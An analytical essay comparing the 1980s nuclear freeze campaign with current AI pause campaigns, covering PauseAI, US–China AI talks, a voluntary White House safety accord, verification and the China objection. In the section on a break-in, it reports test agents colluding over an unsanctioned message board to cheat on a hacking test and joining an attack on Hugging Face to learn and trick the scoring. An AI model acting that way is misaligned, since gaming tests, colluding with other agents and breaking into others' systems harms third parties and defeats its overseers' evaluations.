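PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, resembles the freeze much more closely. It wants to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep such systems safe and under control. Eventually, a binding treaty would ban training the most capable systems worldwide, provide some means of verification and set up a permanent body to enforce the ban. PauseAI rules out a unilateral pause because it expects opponents to say that the West would stop and China would win. Forsberg made her proposal mutual for much the same reason. PauseAI also chose to make a single demand, because it thinks a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

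| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | Who would have to agree | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | The United States and the Soviet Union | Satellites and some inspections |
| *The AI Dilemma*, 2023 | Release of new AI systems to the public | AI companies, by negotiation | Companies would have to show that their systems were safe |
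| PauseAI, 2026 | Training of the most capable AI systems | Many countries, including the United States and China | Verification under a treaty, with a body to enforce it |

PauseAI's proposal is about as easy to explain as the freeze, since both amount to "everyone stops now". It is also about as incomplete as Forsberg's was in 1980. Somebody would still have to define "the most capable systems", which could be as hard as deciding which fighter planes counted as nuclear weapons.

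"Pacing the Frontier", the title of a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, suggests something milder than a freeze. Companies may accept a slower pace more easily than a halt, but "pacing" is a weaker slogan than "freeze" because nobody can tell from the word how slow is slow enough. Employees can add credibility, because they know the technology and have something to lose by criticising it. Listeners may trust them as many Catholics trusted the bishops.

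PauseAI is tiny compared with the freeze at its height. It has run on less than $600,000 since it began and has groups in more than 15 countries. About 300 people joined its London march in early 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far. The Central Park crowd was at least 2,500 times as large. But the freeze movement took only 26 months to get from Forsberg's Call to that rally, partly thanks to existing churches, unions and professional associations. Some AI campaigners are now looking for similar partners. A coalition founded in Pittsburgh in 2026, which wants a treaty between the United States and China, has brought in a Democratic student group and two unions with about 1,000 members each.

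PauseAI's leaders think a campaign has to be organised before the event that alarms the public, because the opportunity it creates won't last. The freeze gives this view some support, because when Reagan's officials frightened people by talking about limited nuclear war, the campaign already had a written proposal and a ballot victory to show them.

Individual campaigners may also have more influence while there are few of them. An Australian volunteer with PauseAI recalls that at a first meeting with a politician's office, the staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, a single letter to a member of parliament led to the offer of a meeting. These are the volunteers' own accounts, a meeting does not commit a politician to a vote, and Australia is not a major developer of advanced AI. Still, an office is more likely to notice its first letter about AI than its ten-thousandth,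 and a person who gets a reply has some evidence that writing was worthwhile.

### Washington and Beijing

A mutual halt would require the American and Chinese governments to negotiate, and in September 2026 they created a forum where they could. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments agree to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up a channel for AI incidents, though the Chinese statement calls the forum an AI dialogue.

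On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is less specific, saying only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI stays "under human control".

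None of this requires anyone to stop building anything. An incident channel is closer to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to a freeze. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The United States and China are still arguing over American limits on exports of advanced AI chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes.

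People who take the freeze as a model can reply that Reagan also opposed it, yet softened his language and brought forward his offer of arms talks. A hostile president is therefore no reason to give up at the start. But Reagan was under pressure from a mass movement, and AI campaigners, though they have a possible forum for their demand, have so far built much less pressure behind it.

### Worried people and untested messages

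Some of the polls that AI campaigners cite measure unease more than support for any policy. One American activist points to polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77% of respondents had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. The Australian volunteer had seen surveys in which about four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms and a fifth thought AI might cause human extinction within 20 years. These polls don't measure how many people would support a slowdown, or how many would still support one if they doubted China was observing it. A pollster who asked about a "mutual, verifiable" halt would probably find strong support, as freeze pollsters did. It would be more useful to ask the same people what they would want if inspectors might miss a violation.

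The volunteer's story also shows that concern alone may accomplish little. Most people in the country were worried, but the politician's staff had apparently heard from none of them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. Fiske's explanation for inaction seems to fit better here than Lifton's, because people openly told pollsters they were worried and may not have known of anything useful to do.

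Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied threat and efficacy separately in messages about AI risk. Campaigners who follow the advice in this literature rely on studies of smoking and vaccines and a few nuclear studies with conflicting results.

A group with a large mailing list could test whether warnings about AI prompt more action when they include a demand. It would write four versions of one appeal, describing the danger either strongly or mildly, and either including or leaving out a demand and someone to send it to. It would assign the versions at random and count how many people wrote to their representatives. If adding the demand raised the response from 10% to 16%, about 500 people per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If it raised the response only from 1% to 1.2%, as the average for environmental messages would imply, the group would need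 more than 40,000 per version. Testing whether a demand matters more when the danger sounds worse would probably take even more people.

### Rewriting a warning

*AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026) picks out a line that contains only danger. Harris says in the film that he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". A parent who believes this has been given a terrible threat and no way to reduce it. A volunteer in a small New England town could say this to her neighbours instead:

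> Some researchers who study AI fear that companies will lose control of it, and that our children could die as a result. Others disagree, but nobody can yet show that far more powerful systems would be safe. The president could ask China to join us in halting the training of those systems, with inspectors checking both countries. American and Chinese officials already have a dialogue about AI where he could raise it. We want our town to ask him to. Will you sign this petition to put the question to our town meeting in March? We need 60 names and have 41. If the town votes yes, we'll send the result to our representative in Congress, ask her to support it, and publish her answer.

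In this version, the president is the decision-maker, the demand is a mutual halt, and the first step is a signature. Neighbours can see progress in the number of names, then in the town's vote and the representative's answer. The next person at the door can also see from the 41 names that she would not be acting alone. A volunteer in Australia would need a different decision-maker, perhaps a prime minister who could press both powers to negotiate.

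The rewrite leaves out the reference to high school because a few people's fears are poor evidence of when a catastrophe might come. If the children start high school safely, parents who remember the prediction may stop listening to the rest. The rewrite also includes the disagreement among experts. This may lose a few signatures, but it gives an opponent less to expose later.

Its weakest words are "with inspectors checking both countries". Neighbours have to believe that a halt would work, and one could reasonably ask how anyone would know what was happening in a Chinese data centre. The volunteer needs an honest answer before she starts canvassing. She should also measure progress by something her own side can't produce, such as whether a halt appears on the agenda when American and Chinese officials next meet. Otherwise she may collect yes votes for years, as the freeze campaign did,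 without learning whether the danger is any smaller.

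## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A volunteer canvassing about the dangers of AI could meet objections that freeze canvassers seldom heard. Some neighbours would doubt that AI could kill anybody, and others would ask whether they'd have to give up a chatbot they use at work. Someone would probably say that China would keep developing AI anyway. Freeze canvassers heard the same objection about the Soviet Union in 1982, but their answers don't work as well for AI.

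### A danger without a Hiroshima

By 1980 people didn't have to rely on physicians to know what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Freeze supporters and Reagan's officials disagreed about how likely a war was and how to prevent one, but they agreed that it would be horrible. AI experts dispute the danger itself. Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run three of the leading AI companies, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. But Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down fears of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

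In Witte's model, people who doubt a threat don't consider what they could do about it, like the householders who ignored radon. The dispute among researchers over AI's dangers also weakens response efficacy, the belief that a proposed action would work. Forsberg could explain that a freeze might prevent a war because a government that isn't afraid of losing its missiles has less reason to fire them first. To explain how an AI halt would help, a supporter must first explain how people would lose control of a system, and researchers disagree about that.

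Tens of thousands of working nuclear warheads already existed when the freeze movement gave its warnings, but no company has yet built an AI system that could overpower humanity. That difference remains even though, as campaigners can point out, nobody had seen a war between the superpowers either. The physicians extrapolated from two small bombs to thousands of large ones, and the figure of 1% a year was a guess about how leaders would behave.

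### A break-in as a demonstration

An accident could persuade some of the doubters. The most obvious candidate so far is from July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents working in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skill, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

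The attack shows that AI systems can do things their makers did not intend, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to The Decoder. The investigators later found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it, and that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The inquiry was brief and covered almost nothing outside a single week. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how well its safeguards worked or how far the break-in went.

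The strontium-90 in baby teeth is a closer precedent than Hiroshima because it too was a small, measurable sign that something had escaped control. But parents could see that the fallout was reaching their own children, while most people had no connection to Hugging Face.

People can also use the attack to argue for opposite policies, as they could with *The Day After*. Supporters of a halt will say that the companies can't control what they build, while opponents will say that investigators worked out what happened and the companies can now tighten their controls. If the studies of the film are a guide, an accident will make people think more about AI for a few weeks without changing what they want the government to do.

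AI campaigners have an advantage over the freeze movement because AI systems misbehave on a small scale fairly often. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. People could use a public log to see whether the problem was getting worse, whereas freeze supporters had no way to measure whether war was becoming more likely. Campaigners who asked for a log would also have to accept the result if incidents became rarer.

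### A product people like

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is something people use for everyday tasks, such as writing job applications. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, or about one person in seven. The freeze also promised to save money, whereas a halt to AI would probably cost money. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that investment in data centres and their equipment has sped up the economy and raised share prices, which has increased the savings of Americans with higher incomes.

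Signing a petition is as easy as it was in 1982, so a lack of self-efficacy isn't the problem. But a person can believe that a halt to AI development would work and still not want one. The smokers whom Maddux and Rogers studied are a better comparison than the people who signed freeze petitions, because quitting meant giving up something they enjoyed.

Campaigners can point out that a ban on training more capable systems would leave existing chatbots and other systems working as well as before. People would lose only future improvements, though some of those, such as new medicines, could be very valuable.

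Suppose more capable AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and a one-year halt would delay this by a year. A million more people would then die. With about eight billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of extra safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk, should accept the halt, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible should reject it. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the argument about lost benefits is mostly an argument about how dangerous AI is. They also leave out the possibility that a halt would make AI more dangerous, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

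In towns near data centres, AI campaigners may be better placed than freeze supporters were. Rugaber and colleagues describe the opposition to the centres as "grassroots" and "bipartisan". The Air Force faced similar resistance when it wanted to move MX missiles around Utah and Nevada. Residents who help to stop a data centre can see the result, which strengthens their belief that they can influence politics.

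But many of these residents may care more about their electricity bills than about extinction. Trump said AI executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs, which could satisfy the residents. The company could also build somewhere else. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would prevent that, at least within the United States, by outlawing the construction of additional AI computing power.

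### When the builders issue the warnings

In 1982 the government built the missiles and told people this made them safer, while doctors, bishops and activists warned of the danger. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both builds AI systems and warns about them. In September 2026 he called on the leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

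This helps campaigners in some ways. Listeners may believe a person who knows the technology, and a company can slow down without waiting for a treaty. But Amodei also says that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", so anyone who trusts him about the danger has a reason to doubt the campaigners' remedy. Sceptics may not trust him about the danger or the remedy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The blogger thezvi argues from the opposite side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence and so encourages other companies to race too.

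The six-week delay is a real concession, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small compared with their pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even with a complete six-week halt, the company would make about 77% more progress in a year than in the year before. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay, but it plainly didn't deter them.

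The physicians were experts on burns but not on arms policy. AI executives similarly know a great deal about how their systems behave and much less about whether two governments could agree on a halt. The physicians' case suggests that a campaigner can quote the executives' warnings about the danger and argue for the remedy separately.

### The White House accord

Official reassurance has also changed since the 1980s. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign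 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord requires nothing of the public, whereas FEMA's evacuation plan would have required millions of people to drive elsewhere and dig shelters. In that respect the accord resembles Reagan's missile shield, which people could believe would protect them without any effort on their part. If enough people find the accord reassuring, it could reduce the pressure for anything stronger, as the 1963 test ban did.

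But outsiders can check whether the companies keep their promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a December 3 meeting that the companies had agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They would also aim to have the board committees meet by then. The General Accounting Office did a lot to expose the weakness of crisis relocation by counting how many plans FEMA had finished. In February 2027 a journalist could make a similar check on the accord by asking each company to name its auditor. The answers wouldn't show whether the companies' models were safe, and each auditor will be working for the company it audits.

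The accord could also lead to something stronger. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. Campaigners could ask Congress to make the audits compulsory and publish the results. That is a much smaller demand than a halt, but a representative could vote for it, and Trump has already endorsed the audits.

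### What inspectors could see

Freeze campaigners expected satellites to do much of the checking, because any new missile leaving a factory would have been a violation.

Inspectors could monitor some of the hardware used for AI. Advanced AI chips come from a small number of manufacturers, so governments could register the chips and track where they go, though smuggling would make the records incomplete. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are huge and use as much electricity as a city. But the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions, and satellite images wouldn't show which they were doing. Since people would expect their chatbots to keep working, the data centres would have to stay open during a halt. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records, and probably to their staff, to learn what the chips were computing.

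Other parts of AI development would be almost impossible to monitor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies gain from American progress. They train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and later buy the same training materials for less. They may also hear about new techniques from researchers or steal secrets. Inspectors could not stop ideas from spreading, and no one can recall an "open-weight" model, which its developer has released for others to download and run. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Chinese hackers have already used one against Taiwanese government websites.

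Unlike missile manufacturers under a nuclear freeze, even honest AI companies might not know when they were breaking the rules. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at a forum in Hong Kong that developers may be unable to tell in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

Cheating could also matter more. A few hundred secret warheads would hardly have changed the Soviet arsenal, but one secret training run might produce a system more capable than any other. The size of the risk depends on how much computing power a cheater could hide. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, a hidden project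 with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would be about 11 months behind them. It would probably do little harm during a six-month pause, but it could pass everyone else during a five-year halt, or sooner if it started from a stolen copy of the best model.

The verification problem therefore does the most to weaken response efficacy, because people have little reason to support a halt that they expect others to break. The best reply is that Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview its staff, which would have been unthinkable at a warhead factory. This shows that close inspection is practical, at least when the company is willing. Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Getting the same access in both countries would be much harder, especially if each side suspected the other's inspectors of stealing its secrets.

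### Would China pull ahead?

Most American critics of a pause say it would hand the lead to China. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge. The argument has also delayed milder measures. In May, Trump called off the signing of an order on government review of new models, saying he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly phoned to warn him. The order Trump eventually signed was voluntary for companies and gave the government 30 days with each model before release, according to NDTV. An early draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies had wanted 14.

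The Washington Free Beacon adds that treaties don't work. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. That is still fewer than the 15 to 25 countries that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have the bomb by the 1970s. The article credits American protection of allies more than the treaty for limiting the spread, and it may be right. But a halt agreed between two rivals would be more like the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which did eliminate those missiles. The article's warning against "unilateral disarmament" is a fair objection to the Sanders bill, but not to a mutual halt.

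The best reply to the China objection is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead.

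These estimates support a slower pace much better than a halt. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would reach the same level in roughly 7 to 14 months and then pass it, so a halt of more than about a year would need China's agreement. The estimates also depend on Chinese companies continuing to copy American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China.

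A mutual halt is also harder to justify to China than the freeze was to the Soviet Union. Forsberg could argue that the two superpowers should both stop because their arsenals were about equal. China is behind in AI, so a halt now would keep it behind. Chinese experts told Qi, who writes for the state-run Global Times, that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount".

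At the forum, Gao suggested a narrower demand for restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. The proposals differ, but they overlap more with each other than either does with a general halt.

The United States may also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Americans had a similar difficulty in 1982, when the two sides of the freeze debate counted different weapons and disagreed about whether the United States or the Soviet Union was ahead. The disagreement hardly mattered, because both countries could retaliate. AI offers no such reassurance, because a large enough lead might give one country a decisive advantage.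 If so, the fear of falling behind is more reasonable than it was in the 1980s, and campaigners can't answer it by saying that both countries already have enough.

### Seven years, or two

Seven years passed between the first freeze votes in November 1980 and the treaty on medium-range missiles. An AI campaign that won its first votes at the end of 2026 and moved at the same speed would get its treaty at the end of 2033.

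Forecasts differ on how long a new movement would have to succeed, from about two years to more than twenty. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The institute set a demanding standard, under which AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

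Timing matters more for AI because the danger may not be spread evenly over the years. If the chance of a nuclear war was 1% a year, delaying a treaty by a year added about one percentage point of risk. A halt that comes a year after people have lost control of an AI system is useless. This weakens response efficacy even for someone who thinks a halt would work and that campaigners will eventually win one.

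Campaigners can reply that the freeze movement had effects well before 1987. Within 17 months of the first votes, Reagan was saying that a nuclear war could not be won, and a month later he offered talks on strategic weapons. AI policy has moved faster. The White House accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, though the companies' own worries probably contributed more to it than public pressure did. On a short timeline, campaigners should therefore expect to win delays, audits and inspections before a treaty. But they can't count on a new leader like Gorbachev coming to power in time, and a warning that names a year will lose them support if that year passes without a catastrophe.

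The table sorts the lessons of the freeze by how well they survive these differences.

| Lesson from the freeze | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people what to ask for, and whom to ask | Carries over | Ordinary people still can't remove the danger themselves |
| Organise before the event that alarms people | Carries over | Attention to an accident will probably fade within weeks |
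| Don't exaggerate | Carries over | Experts already disagree, so opponents will find mistakes quickly |
| Keep up the pressure after a partial success | Carries over | A voluntary accord may calm people without making them safer |
| Describe the catastrophe | Needs changing | There is no Hiroshima to point to, so campaigners need documented incidents and honest uncertainty |
| Put the demand to governments | Needs changing | Companies and local authorities can also slow things down |
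| Ask both sides to stop now | Needs changing | The demand has to say which training would stop and for how long |
| Rely mostly on satellites | Needs changing | Satellites can find a data centre, but inspectors have to go inside |
| Tell people that stopping will save money | Fails | Many people use AI and profit from it |
| Argue that the two sides are equal | Fails | A halt now would keep China behind |
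| Argue that a little cheating won't matter | Fails | One secret training run might change who is ahead |
| Assume that a late treaty is nearly as good as an early one | Fails | A halt is useless once people have lost control |
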